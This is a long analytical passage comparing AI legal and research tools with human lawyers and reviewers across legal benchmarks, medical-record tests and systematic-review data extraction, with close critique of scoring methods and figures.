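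The models are also old. The court-decision task is part of LegalBench, a large collection of legal reasoning tasks. Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* lists Claude Fable 5 first in October 2026 with an average of 88.6% on the collection, but that average does not show whether the newest models still struggle with the court-decision task.

### Lawyers and legal AI tools on the same work

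The most favored nation question comes from the *Vals Legal AI Report* of February 2025, which does include human scores. Vals AI tested four products: Harvey's Assistant, Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel, vLex's Vincent AI, and Vecflow's Oliver. These products are systems built around language models. CoCounsel, for example, draws on several GPT and Gemini models, and Harvey's Assistant makes between 30 and 1,500 model calls for each request.

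Eight law firms, mostly large American ones, wrote the questions and supplied the ideal answers. Cognia Law, a legal services company, found "average" independent lawyers with suitable skills. Vals AI does not say how many. The lawyers received the same instructions and documents as the tools, had two weeks, and worked without generative AI. They did not know they were taking part in a test, so they presumably treated the questions as ordinary client work.

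To score a response, Vals AI split the ideal answer into separate points, called checks, and a language model decided whether the response passed each one. Failed checks got a second review. The score is the share of checks passed, except in the extraction task, where it is the average over questions.

| Task | Lawyers | Best tool | Tools tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a document | 70.1 | 94.8 (Harvey) | 4 |
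| Summaries | 50.3 | 77.2 (CoCounsel) | 4 |
| Questions about legal transcripts | 53.7 | 77.8 (Harvey) | 2 |
| Extracting passages and figures | 71.1 | 75.1 (Harvey) | 4 |
| Chronologies | 80.2 | 80.2 (Harvey) | 3 |
| Redlining | 79.7 | 65.0 or 59.4 (Harvey) | 2 |
| Research in company filings | 70.1 | 55.2 (Oliver) | 1 |

The choice of participants favored the tools because vendors decided which tasks to enter and could withdraw before publication. The weakest results are therefore the most likely to be missing. LexisNexis withdrew from all seven tasks, Harvey from the company filings task, and vLex from the chronology task. At least one vendor was also a customer of Vals AI.

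Comparing lawyers with the best of several tools also favors the tools. The four tools averaged 70.4% on extraction, slightly less than the lawyers, and even Harvey's 4-point lead is within the margin of error. The lead of almost 25 points on questions about documents is far too large to be chance. All four tools beat the lawyers on those questions, though Vincent AI did so by less than 3 points.

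### What the short answers left out

On the document questions, Harvey passed 73 of the 77 checks and the lawyers passed 54. Vals AI attributes much of this gap to the lawyers' terse answers. For example, when asked whether a contract could be terminated for cause or breach, the lawyers correctly said yes, but unlike all four tools, they did not mention that in some circumstances the other side first gets time to fix the problem.

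An omission like this can do harm. A tenant told only that she may end her lease if the landlord breaches it could move out before his time to fix the problem has run out. But the lawyers may have known about this period and left it out because they thought the client wanted a short answer. Vals AI notes that they lacked the context they would normally have, such as who would read the answer and why. The study did not also ask the same lawyers for every condition and exception, which would have shown what they overlooked and what they chose to leave out.

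Some required points are easy for anyone to miss. One question, based on 167 pages of government guidance, asked what an employer should do when an employee can't work on certain weekdays for religious reasons. The lawyers got half the credit. They explained that the employer must accommodate the employee unless this causes undue hardship, but left out that the accommodation only has to be reasonable and that the employer must assume the belief is sincere. Oliver was the only one of the five to include every point.

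Brevity can't explain all of the lawyers' losses. One question about a transcript was how many lawyers were present to represent Elizabeth Holmes, the former head of the blood-testing company Theranos. Page 2 lists three lawyers for her. On page 14, two lawyers from another firm state that they represent both the company and Holmes as its chief executive, so the correct answer was five. The human lawyers answered three, citing page 2. Scattered evidence causes this kind of reading error, and only Vincent AI avoided it.

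The lawyers scored lowest on summaries, which depend the most on judgment. One task was to summarize the new filing requirements in a document of more than 100 pages in a single paragraph. The ideal answer included the rule that investment advisers must report suspicious transactions of at least $5,000. Most of the tools left this out, as did a response that earned 75%. The law firm that wrote the question also supplied the checks, and Vals AI acknowledges that another firm might have wanted other facts, so a low score means that a summary didn't match one firm's view of what matters.

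The lawyers did best on chronologies, where a reader has to decide which events to include. Vals AI suggests that practicing lawyers find this easier. But Harvey matched them, and CoCounsel was only about 2 points behind. Even on a five-page decision of the US labor relations board, the average score was 78.2%, and only CoCounsel included all ten expected milestones with every detail.

### Forty fields in three credit agreements

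The hardest extraction question covered 40 fields across three credit agreements. The reported percentages are consistent with 120 checks, 40 for each agreement.

| Reader | Fields correct | Share |
|---|---|---|
| CoCounsel | 74 | 61.7% |
| Vincent AI | 48 | 40.0% |
| Lawyers | 47 | 39.2% |
| Harvey Assistant | 44 | 36.7% |
| Oliver | 14 | 11.7% |

CoCounsel clearly did better than the lawyers, but someone relying on its table would still have had to find and correct 46 fields. Harvey, the best tool on the extraction task overall, did slightly worse than the lawyers here. This was one of 30 equally weighted questions, so the average doesn't show how badly everyone did on the longest list.

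The tools failed to complete even a much shorter list. One question asked for any text about disclaimers of warranties in a contract that had three such clauses. Every tool found at least one, but none found all three.

### Where the lawyers led

Redlining means marking proposed changes in a contract. Some questions required amending a clause to match a standard, and others required explaining changes already marked. The tools did well when given both versions of a clause as plain text. They had trouble adjusting one provision to meet several requirements at once, and often just inserted the standard wording.

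The AI products also struggled to see the marked changes. In one example, someone had added one paragraph on page 11 of a license agreement in PDF. The lawyers found the paragraph and explained that the licensor would now cover the licensee's losses from certain claims. Vincent AI could not tell the changes from the original text and asked for both versions. Harvey reported the real change along with many that nobody had made. Part of the lawyers' lead therefore comes from seeing the formatting rather than from legal knowledge. Vals AI also tested both products through their general assistants because their redlining features did not suit the questions.

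Harvey's redlining score is 65.0% in the report's table but 59.4% in its text. The lower figure is more likely to be right, because 41 of the task's 69 checks is 59.4% and no whole number of checks gives 65.0%. The lawyers lead by 20 points if the score is 59.4% and by 15 if it is 65.0%. With only 69 checks, a 15-point lead could just about be due to chance.

In the other task that lawyers won, the respondents had to search EDGAR, the US Securities and Exchange Commission's public database of company filings. For one question, they had to find the last day shareholders could sell a certain BlackRock fund on the exchange, without being told which document to check. The answer was in a supplement to the fund's prospectus, filed as a "Form 497K", so anyone who knew that form could narrow the search. The lawyers found the date, August 12, 2024, and Oliver returned nothing.

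This 15-point lead is weak evidence of a general human advantage. Oliver was the only tool left in the task, and it may not have had access to every type of filing, while the lawyers could use Google and EDGAR's search page. The scores of 70.1% and 55.2% may also include some of the citation checks that Vals AI describes as scored separately, because the 100 accuracy checks it lists can only give whole percentages.

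### Minutes and half hours

The lawyers reported how long each answer took them, and the tools were 6 to 80 times as fast as the lawyers. Harvey and CoCounsel averaged less than a minute per answer, including file upload, while Oliver often needed five minutes or more. If Oliver was the tool that was six times as fast, the lawyers averaged at least half an hour per answer.

At an average reading speed, a person reads about 7,000 words in half an hour. Some questions in the study came with documents of 100 to 900 pages, so the lawyers probably searched and skimmed, like the reviewers in LongBench v2. But the lawyers, unlike the reviewers, had two weeks and could have read everything. The study is therefore closer to ordinary paid work than to a timed exam, but it does not measure how well lawyers do when they read every page.

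### Questions about the law itself

Vals AI's *VLAIR* report on legal research, published in October 2025, compared lawyers from a US firm with four AI products on 200 questions about American law. The questions came without documents, so the study tests whether respondents know the law or can find it. The lawyers could use any research tool that didn't use generative AI.

The grading was more careful than in February. At least two lawyers or law librarians scored each answer without knowing who had written it. Accuracy made up 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources 40%, and clarity 10%. The lawyers scored 69%. *The problem with 'human in the loop' AI?* (Kahn, 2025) reports scores of 74% for ChatGPT, 76% for Midpage, 77% for Alexi and 78% for Counsel Stack. On accuracy alone, LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports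 71% for the lawyers and 79% to 81% for the products.

ChatGPT was as accurate as the three products made for lawyers but cited weaker sources. Access to legal databases apparently improved the legal products' sourcing more than their accuracy.

A few questions depended on a word's specialist meaning. One was whether California law lets a buyer undo a purchase, or claim triple damages, if a "sponsor" sells through an unlicensed "broker". In finance, a sponsor is an investment firm and a broker is a dealer in securities. The lawyers understood this and got full marks. The AI products scored between 3% and 80%, because they treated the question as one about real estate, cited the wrong provisions, or both. As with the most favored nation clause, a reader needs to know the field's vocabulary before looking anything up.

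The AI products did better than the lawyers, however, on a question about whether the Federal Trade Commission has authority over nonprofit organizations. It generally does not, but there are exceptions for groups that serve their members' financial interests. The AI products explained the exceptions and scored 80% to 100%, while the lawyers left them out and scored 18%.

Vals AI reports that the products beat the lawyers on 75% of the questions, by an average of 31 points, and that the lawyers led by an average of 9 points where they were ahead. Together, these figures would give the products an average lead of 21 points, but their lead in the overall scores, which are safer to rely on, is about 7.

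The report also credits lawyers with an edge in comparing the laws of several states, but there is little evidence for this. Only 14 questions involved more than one jurisdiction, and only one asked for a survey of all 50 states. Scores on the 14 questions were 14 points lower on average, but ChatGPT's did not fall.

LawNext reports that the lawyers took about 23 minutes per answer. Hurlburt (2025), in *Readme*, gives 25 minutes, compared with under five for the legal products and almost no wait for ChatGPT. Hurlburt, who works at the law firm Dentons, takes the short times as a sign that the questions were fairly simple. He also notes that the AI answers were two to three times as long as the lawyers'. The extra length gives them more chances to include what a grader is looking for, as in February.

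The best-known legal products are again missing from the study, because Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part and vLex withdrew before publication. The results therefore do not show what the strongest tools of 2025 could do.

A Stanford study from June 2026 used a harder human comparison, with 16 law professors. They wrote answers to 40 questions about contract law, then judged answers without knowing whether a colleague or a model had written them. The professors preferred the AI answer in 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons (Toohey, *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds*, 2026). They also flagged AI answers as misleading or harmful far less often than their colleagues' answers (Scottish Legal News, *Invitation to cheat*).

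It is therefore hard to argue that models in general lack enough knowledge of contract law. But the professors answered separate questions rather than reading a 90-page file. A model with the knowledge may still fail to apply it to a document, just as some models retrieved a company's financial risk but didn't use it in their advice.

### Whole legal assignments

The newest legal tests give AI agents whole assignments. Harvey published its Legal Agent Benchmark in May 2026, with 1,250 tasks from 24 areas of law. Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra describe one task in *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (2026). A client wants to buy a fictional software company for $458 million, and the agent receives a short instruction and a folder of files. Eight of the files are important contracts, and others may be irrelevant. The agent has to find the provisions that apply when the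 company changes hands, assess the risks and write a memo for the board.

Experts' 57 criteria for this memo cover nine legal issues planted in the files. One requires the memo to mention an exclusive license that stops being exclusive after the sale, and another requires it to reconcile contracts that define a change of control differently. As with the most favored nation clause, the agent must recognize provisions, report their conditions and rank them by importance, but here it must do so many times.

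An agent passes only if it meets every criterion. Grupen and colleagues argue that a memo with eight of ten risks is not 80% useful, because one of the missing risks could change the deal's terms or surface after the deal closes. This standard is sensible for a memo that goes straight to the board but too strict for a first draft that a lawyer will check and complete.

Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* gives results from November 2026 for 120 unpublished tasks. Three models judge the agents' work and also check each document against the source files. An agent scores zero on a task if its work contains a material hallucination, meaning an unsupported statement that would mislead the reader on an important point. The table shows four of the agents, all at maximum effort.

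| Agent | Tasks passed | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 20.8% | 94.4% | 0.03 | $7.33 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.0% | 93.8% | 0.06 | $6.35 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 8.9% | 96.0% | 1.68 | $3.43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 7.2% | 91.0% | 0.75 | $39.84 |

The best agent meets 94.4% of the criteria but meets all of them in only one task in five. The public tasks have about 60 criteria each. If the private tasks have a similar number and the misses were independent, the agent would meet every criterion in only about 3% of tasks, so the misses must be concentrated in some of the tasks.

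Muse Spark 1.3, from Meta, meets the most criteria of the four and would rank first on that measure alone, but it passes fewer than half as many tasks as Astra for Law. Its answers evidently include nearly everything they should, but they also contain an average of 1.68 material hallucinations per task.

Legal tailoring may help a little. *Introducing Astra for Law* (OpenAI, 2026) describes Astra for Law as OpenAI's general model with settings, tools and context for legal work. The version tested in November passed the equivalent of seven more tasks out of 120 than GPT-6.2 Astra. When Artificial Analysis first ran the benchmark in July, Claude Fable 5 led with 14.2%, but the tasks and scoring have changed since, so the rise to 20.8% does not measure progress.

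No lawyer has been scored on this benchmark, so we don't know how far 20.8% is from a good lawyer's score. The lawyers in the February 2025 study passed between 50% and 80% of the checks on most tasks, and at that rate they would fail almost any assignment with 57 criteria. But they were answering shorter questions for an imaginary client, and an associate who expects a partner to review a memo line by line would surely include more.

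### Patient records

Someone reviewing an insurance claim after an accident may have to piece together what happened from 150 medical visits. Wisedocs, a company that works with medical claims, built a test of this task called Medical Long Context Reasoning (MLCR). The company's *Benchmarking LLMs For Medical Document Work* describes ten invented cases of 25,000 to 64,000 tokens, each with 50 to 150 summaries from various medical specialties. The questions fall into six tiers.

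| Tier | What the reader has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Find one labeled fact | How long was the hospital stay? |
| Medium | Combine a few facts | What was the most recent work status? |
| Hard | Follow something through the whole record | What was the longest gap in treatment? |
| Expert | Judge what the whole record means | Why has the patient been unable to return to work? |
| Compound | Answer several questions at once | Which operations took place, and how much physical therapy followed? |
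| Compound, with a missing fact | Answer one part and report that the record lacks the other | Which drug did the patient receive, and which specialist (where no referral exists)? |

A careful reader without medical training could find the longest gap in treatment by comparing dates. But no document states the answers to the expert questions, such as what a series of contradictory surgical recommendations shows about how the doctors made their decisions. To answer that question, a reader must know which recommendations conflict and whether a change in the patient's condition would explain the differences.

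Wisedocs first rejects any answer more than three times as long as the reference answer. Three models then judge each remaining answer for completeness and for accuracy, which means containing no false statement. The length limit removes an advantage that the AI products may have had in the legal studies, where a long answer could pass extra checks with little penalty.

Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA* uses only the expert and compound questions. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Sol had the highest accuracy, at 98.9%, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest completeness, at 64.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest share of answers that were complete and did not contradict the record, at 43.9%.

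These three scores belong to different models, and the combined scores show that the models fail in different ways. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave a complete answer 64.8% of the time, but only 41.7% of its answers were both complete and free of contradictions. About 23% therefore contained all the key facts but also at least one contradiction. GPT-6.2 Sol almost never contradicted the record, but it is not among the top three on the combined score, so at least 57% of its answers were accurate but incomplete, much like those of the lawyers who left out the period for putting a breach right.

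When Wisedocs mixed unrelated insurance and medical forms into the records, accuracy fell only slightly, and mostly in smaller models with reasoning switched off. On the hardest questions, more reasoning improved some models' scores and lowered others'.

MLCR cannot show that people do better than models, because no person has taken it. People validated the reference answers, and Wisedocs plans to compare models with professionals on speed and cost, but it has published no human score. A claims reviewer working through 150 visits might also leave out a key fact in half of the answers. The test may be easier than real files, since its cases are tidy summaries instead of the original notes.

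## Extracting data from scientific papers

No person has taken the patient-record test, but human scores exist for a similar job, collecting results from published medical studies. Reviewers do this for a systematic review, which answers a research question, such as whether a drug lowers blood pressure in older adults, by combining the results of every relevant study. They have to find each study and copy its numbers correctly, and several research teams have measured how often they succeed.

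### From thousands of papers to one table

The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science's Most Trusted Tool* describes the usual steps of a review. In screening, two or three researchers read the titles and abstracts of up to tens of thousands of papers, then read the promising ones in full and decide which to include. They then extract the data by entering the results and other details of each included paper in a form they designed beforehand. If the studies are similar enough, a meta-analysis combines their results into one estimate. Lin and Yeh (2026) estimate in *meta-pipe* that a traditional review takes about 1,100 hours of work over 67 weeks.

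Screening mostly means applying criteria. A paper may test the right drug and still not belong in the review because its participants were too young or it had no comparison group.

The number a reviewer needs may be in the text, a table, a figure or an appendix, and sometimes it has to be calculated because the paper doesn't state it. Slides on the training site of Cochrane, an organization that publishes health reviews, show a model calculating the number of women in each group of a trial by subtracting the men from the total. Many trials also report a result twice, once for everyone assigned to a treatment and once for those who followed it as planned. Lin and Yeh built a system that uses Claude models to carry out reviews, and its known errors include confusing these two groups, taking numbers from the wrong table and mistaking a secondary outcome for the main one.

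### Sensitivity and specificity

Two numbers describe how well a reader screens:

sensitivity = relevant papers kept / all relevant papers

specificity = irrelevant papers rejected / all irrelevant papers

Suppose 20 of 1,000 papers belong in a review. A reader who keeps 18 of them has a sensitivity of 90%. If the reader also keeps 49 of the other 980, the specificity is 95%. Even so, 49 of the 67 papers kept are irrelevant, because there were so many more irrelevant papers than relevant ones.

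It is easy to raise either sensitivity or specificity if you let the other fall. Someone who keeps every paper has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero. Reviewers usually care more about sensitivity, because keeping an irrelevant paper means some extra reading, while a relevant paper rejected early is missing from every later step.

### otto-SR against human reviewers

In *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (June 2025), Cao, Arora and colleagues reported that their system, otto-SR, screened papers and extracted data better than people. According to the project's page, *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, Gemini 2.0 Flash converts the PDFs to text, GPT-4.1 screens them and o3-mini extracts the data. The people in the comparison were graduate-level researchers who followed the traditional procedure, in which two people do each step.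 The table shows the results in percent.

| Measure | otto-SR | People |
|---|---|---|
| Screening, sensitivity | 96.7 | 81.7 |
| Screening, specificity | 97.9 | 98.1 |
| Extraction, accuracy | 93.1 | 79.7 |

If 20 of 1,000 papers were relevant, otto-SR would find 19 and people would find 16, and both would wrongly keep about 20 others. Across both steps, if screening and extraction errors are independent, otto-SR would correctly include 90% of the data points that belong in a review, and people would correctly include 65%.

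These scores depend on how the researchers decided what was correct. For screening, they used 32,357 papers from five published reviews and treated the original reviewers' final decisions as the answer key, so those reviewers would score 100% by definition. A new group of people, given the same papers, reproduced only 81.7% of the original inclusions. Carelessness probably explains some of that gap, but the original teams also knew their subject and had written the criteria, and written criteria rarely settle every borderline case.

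The answer key also marks readers wrong for keeping an eligible paper that the original team overlooked. This lowers the measured specificity of both otto-SR and people.

Elicit, which sells a competing tool, gives a very different estimate of human screening, with pairs of reviewers reaching 98% sensitivity and 69% specificity on abstracts. In the example, such a pair would find nearly all of the 20 relevant papers but also keep about 300 irrelevant ones. It makes sense for reviewers to be this lenient with abstracts, because they can still reject a doubtful paper after reading it in full. The reviewers in the otto-SR study were apparently much stricter. Their strictness may therefore explain part of otto-SR's 15-point lead in sensitivity, although otto-SR matched their specificity while missing far fewer papers.

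The extraction test covered 4,495 data points from 495 studies. Adjudicators re-examined the original reviews' entries without knowing whose they were, and the corrected entries became the answer key. This is fairer than simply trusting the original reviews, but Lin and Yeh point out that otto-SR's evaluation used a language model as a judge.

### Twelve reviews in two days

The researchers then had otto-SR repeat and update all 12 Cochrane reviews in one issue, starting from 146,276 search results. The reported figures imply, if quartiles were calculated in the usual way, that otto-SR wrongly excluded no studies in nine of the reviews and at least one in each of the other three. It found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. The first version of the paper gives a median of two additional studies per review, so a few reviews must account for most of the 50 extra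 studies. With the new data, two reviews gained a statistically significant result and one lost one.

According to the first version, this took two days and replaced about 12 work-years. *Why can't Epidemiology be automated (yet)?* (2025) notes that the figure assumes one year per review, but a review that takes a year to appear does not occupy one person full-time for a year. At 1,100 hours each, 12 reviews take 13,200 hours, or a little over seven work-years. Lin and Yeh also cite a workflow that needs only 61 hours per review, which would reduce the total to about five months. otto-SR also did only part of the work counted in the 12 work-years, since its users have to supply the search results and write up the findings.

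The paper's claims became more modest over time. In 2025, Cao and colleagues concluded that language models can conduct reviews "autonomously" and with "superhuman performance". A later abstract, on the website of the health economics society ISPOR, dropped "autonomously" but kept "superhuman" and the figures of two days and 12 work-years. The latest version drops these too and describes otto-SR's performance as high. It also adds a test of judging each study's risk of bias and states that two people reviewed every discrepancy with the original Cochrane reviews. The new meta-analyses use data that people had verified.

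The screening and extraction scores are the same in all versions and measure the system by itself, but the Cochrane results show what otto-SR achieves together with human checkers. If those checks took weeks, the two-day figure is a poor guide to how long a finished review would take.

Outsiders have had little chance to test any of this. A health librarian writing on UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR* page could not assess the tool in July 2025 because the developers had not released it, and the page describes it as still unreleased in 2026. Lin and Yeh note that the Otto-SR paper is a preprint and reports no costs. Even so, they regard its Cochrane test as a standard of evidence that their own system has not yet met.

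The problem extends beyond one tool. Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues' *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well* found that studies in this field rarely report safeguards that others can verify. Christian Cao, who leads otto-SR, is one of its co-authors. Cochrane lets its authors use AI tools if they can show that the tools don't compromise a review's rigor. It is testing two commercial products, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, with its own review teams and expects results in late 2026.

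Results from other groups suggest that models often screen studies well, but not always. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* tested three models on the abstracts for five reviews. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 kept at least 90% of the eligible studies in every review, while Qwen 2.5 kept between 77% and 89%. The smallest review had 20 eligible studies, so a model that kept 90% of them would still lose two.

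Padarha, Kearns and colleagues (2026) automated reviews of nine dangerous pathogens in *AgentSLR*, from the search to the report. They describe the results as comparable to those of human researchers and report a time of 20 hours instead of about seven weeks, a 58-fold speed-up. That figure includes nights and weekends in the seven weeks. Compared with seven 40-hour working weeks, the speed-up is 14-fold.

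### Numbers that models leave out

Extraction results vary much more. Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2025), in *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?*, gave three models 58 trials from six published meta-analyses on high blood pressure, diabetes and bone disorders. The researchers extracted the correct answers by hand from the trials instead of copying them from the meta-analyses, and two trained staff members checked them. Gemini graded the models' answers, and its labels matched human reviewers' labels on 96% of a sample of 900 fields.

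The study measures recall, the share of required items a model extracted, and precision, the share of its extracted items that were correct. The table shows both, in percent, for statistical results such as group sizes, averages and confidence intervals. The generic prompt was the same for every trial, while the tailored prompt named the outcomes the meta-analysis needed.

| Model | Recall, generic | Recall, tailored | Precision, generic | Precision, tailored |
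|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 44.5 | 76.0 | 91.1 | 95.2 |
| Grok-3 | 38.9 | 69.7 | 93.9 | 92.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 21.4 | 38.1 | 85.6 | 81.4 |

The models usually extracted data correctly, but they left out a lot of it. Missing items made up 87.8% of all errors, and wrong values made up 10.3%. For example, one model gave the size of a control group as 32 instead of 17. GPT-6.2 Sol's answers about patient records were similarly accurate but incomplete.

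The generic prompt makes the problem look worse than it is. Human reviewers work from a form that lists what to look for, and a model that isn't told which outcomes matter will leave some out. The tailored prompt is closer to the human task, and it raised recall by an average of 15 points across all kinds of data. Combining the answers of all three models raised recall by 6 points, and asking a model to review its own work raised it by only 2. Even with the tailored prompt, the best model missed about a quarter of the statistics.

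Li and colleagues conclude that such models can't yet extract data for a meta-analysis without human help. They measured the models against a perfect score and didn't test any people. The models they used were inexpensive or are now old. In *Evaluating the Performance of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Data Extraction Automation*, a newer model filled in forms with 106 variables and reached 96.6% recall and 98.2% precision, with 96.4% recall on outcome data. The two studies used different papers and forms, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the model, but models evidently don't have to leave out a quarter of the numbers.

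### When human reviewers disagree

Some items have no clearly correct value. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread* (Cinar, Ozkose and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 with human reviewers on 536 papers presenting computer models of COVID-19 that simulate individual people and how they infect one another. Two trained reviewers had filled in 21 fields for every paper, and a third had settled their disagreements. The GPT models received the full PDF and the same instructions and answer options as the reviewers.

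GPT-5 matched the final human entries on 85.0% of free-text fields, 84.0% of single-choice fields and 66.0% of multiple-choice fields, where a reader ticks everything that applies. GPT-5 may have trouble with lists, but there are two other possible explanations for the lower multiple-choice score.

One is the scoring. If A is the set of items in the human entry and B the set in GPT-5's, the scores are:

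multiple choice = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

free text = |A ∩ B| / min(|A|, |B|)

Suppose the human entry lists calibration, sensitivity analysis and validation, and GPT-5 lists only calibration and validation. The first formula gives two out of three, or 67%. The second, used for a different type of field, gives two out of two, or 100%, because it ignores whatever the shorter answer leaves out. Cinar and colleagues warn that the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable.

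The other explanation is the subject matter. Only four fields are multiple-choice, and two of them cover the authors' academic disciplines. GPT-5 scored 60.2% on the main disciplines and 37.4% on their subdivisions. It averaged 83.1% on the other two fields, which cover the paper's stated assumptions and evaluation methods. That is about the same as its score on single-choice fields. Most of the shortfall therefore comes from classifying authors by discipline, and a paper may not give enough information to do that.

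Human reviewers did not find the form easy either. On average, the two reviewers of a paper agreed on 74% of their entries. If a reviewer gives the final answer with probability q on yes-or-no questions, and the two reviewers' errors are independent, they agree with probability:

q² + (1 − q)²

This equals 74% when q is about 85%. With many possible answers, two mistaken reviewers would seldom make the same mistake, and q would be about 86%. GPT-5's average agreement with the final entries was 81.7%, so by this estimate it did nearly as well as a single trained reviewer would. The comparison is rough because GPT-5 benefited from partial credit for incomplete answers, while the reviewers benefited because the final entries were based on their own answers.

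The study doesn't break human agreement down by field, so it can't fully show whether low scores come from hard fields or weak models. The two GPT models gave the same subdivisions of disciplines only 49.4% of the time, which suggests that the categories are hard to apply consistently. On whether a paper extends an existing simulation, the models agreed with each other 87.1% of the time but with the human entries only 77.6% and 80.0%. Cinar and colleagues suspect errors in those human entries. But both models come from OpenAI and may share training data and mistakes.

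One field records whether the authors state the purpose of their simulation. GPT-5's perfect score on this field doesn't show that it can extract this information, because the human entry is "yes" for all 536 papers and a model that always answered "yes" would score the same.

### Minutes per paper

The human reviewers needed about a year for the 536 papers, while each GPT model processed all of them for less than $10, or under two cents a paper. The models' advantage in speed can be much smaller than their advantage in cost. In *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction*, a study of 11 papers, ChatGPT took 3.5 hours and people took about 25 to 30, which made ChatGPT seven to nine times as fast.

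The time people take to extract data varies widely with the length of the extraction form. In *Creating efficiencies in the extraction of data from randomized trials*, one reviewer took a median of 16.4 minutes to extract a trial's data and a second took 8.0 minutes to verify it. People took about 240 minutes per paper to extract the 106 variables in the Claude 3.7 Sonnet study.

Claude alone took 4.5 minutes per paper. Adding a human check brought the total to 64.5 minutes, so checking took most of the time, but the combination was still almost four times as fast as people working without Claude.

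Starting from a machine's first draft saves little time if the draft is poor. *Creating efficiencies* also tested ExaCT, an older text-mining program. Reviewers took 13.8 minutes to check and correct its output, only 2.6 minutes less than they took to extract the data themselves.

### A model's draft with a human check

The largest trial of this combination ran within six reviews already under way. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (*Annals of Internal Medicine*, 2025), Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues tested a method in which a Claude model made the first draft and a person verified it. They compared it with extraction done entirely by people, on 9,341 items from 63 studies. Adjudicators who did not know which method had produced an entry judged the results against a standard that the preprint describes as an enhanced human extraction.

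| Measure | Claude, then a person | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Required items found | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Extracted items that were correct | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |

Using Claude saved a median of 41 minutes per study. It also raised accuracy by 2 points, a small gain but larger than the margins of error. The rates of major errors with and without Claude were too close to tell apart. Gartlehner and colleagues caution that time was hard to track and that classifying errors took judgment.

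Missing items were the most common error with both methods. The people in this trial missed 13.5% of the items they should have found, so omissions are not unique to models. After the human check, 9.0% of the items were still wrong or missing. Checking the entries in a draft, like checking the pages a model cites, doesn't reveal what is missing.

The two methods produced matching entries for only 77.2% of the items. But the adjudicators judged one method right on 91.0% of the items and the other on 89.0%, so both must have been right on at least 80.0%. The adjudicators therefore accepted two different answers for at least 260 items, for example because one was more detailed. A test with only one accepted answer per item would have marked one of the two wrong.

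The trial also makes otto-SR's lead look smaller. People working without a model were 89.0% accurate in the trial, compared with 79.7% in the otto-SR study. Against 89.0%, otto-SR's 93.1% would be a lead of 4 points instead of 13. The lower figure is not unusual, however. Two medical researchers in *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* scored 80% alone and 85% with a model's suggestions, which also cut their time per task from 114 to 83 seconds. Human accuracy evidently depends heavily on the form, the papers and the procedure.

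Smaller studies provide weaker evidence of time savings. In *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, a randomized trial on emerging infectious diseases, people averaged 27.5 minutes with a model and 34.5 without one, but the difference could be due to chance. Every answer was correct in both conditions, so the task was too easy to show any effect on accuracy.

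In the *Annals* trial, the typical saving was 41 minutes per study. The six reviews had about ten studies each, so this comes to roughly seven hours per review, or less than 1% of the 1,100 hours that Lin and Yeh give for a traditional one. Reviewers could save more time on screening, because they have to look at thousands of papers to find those ten.
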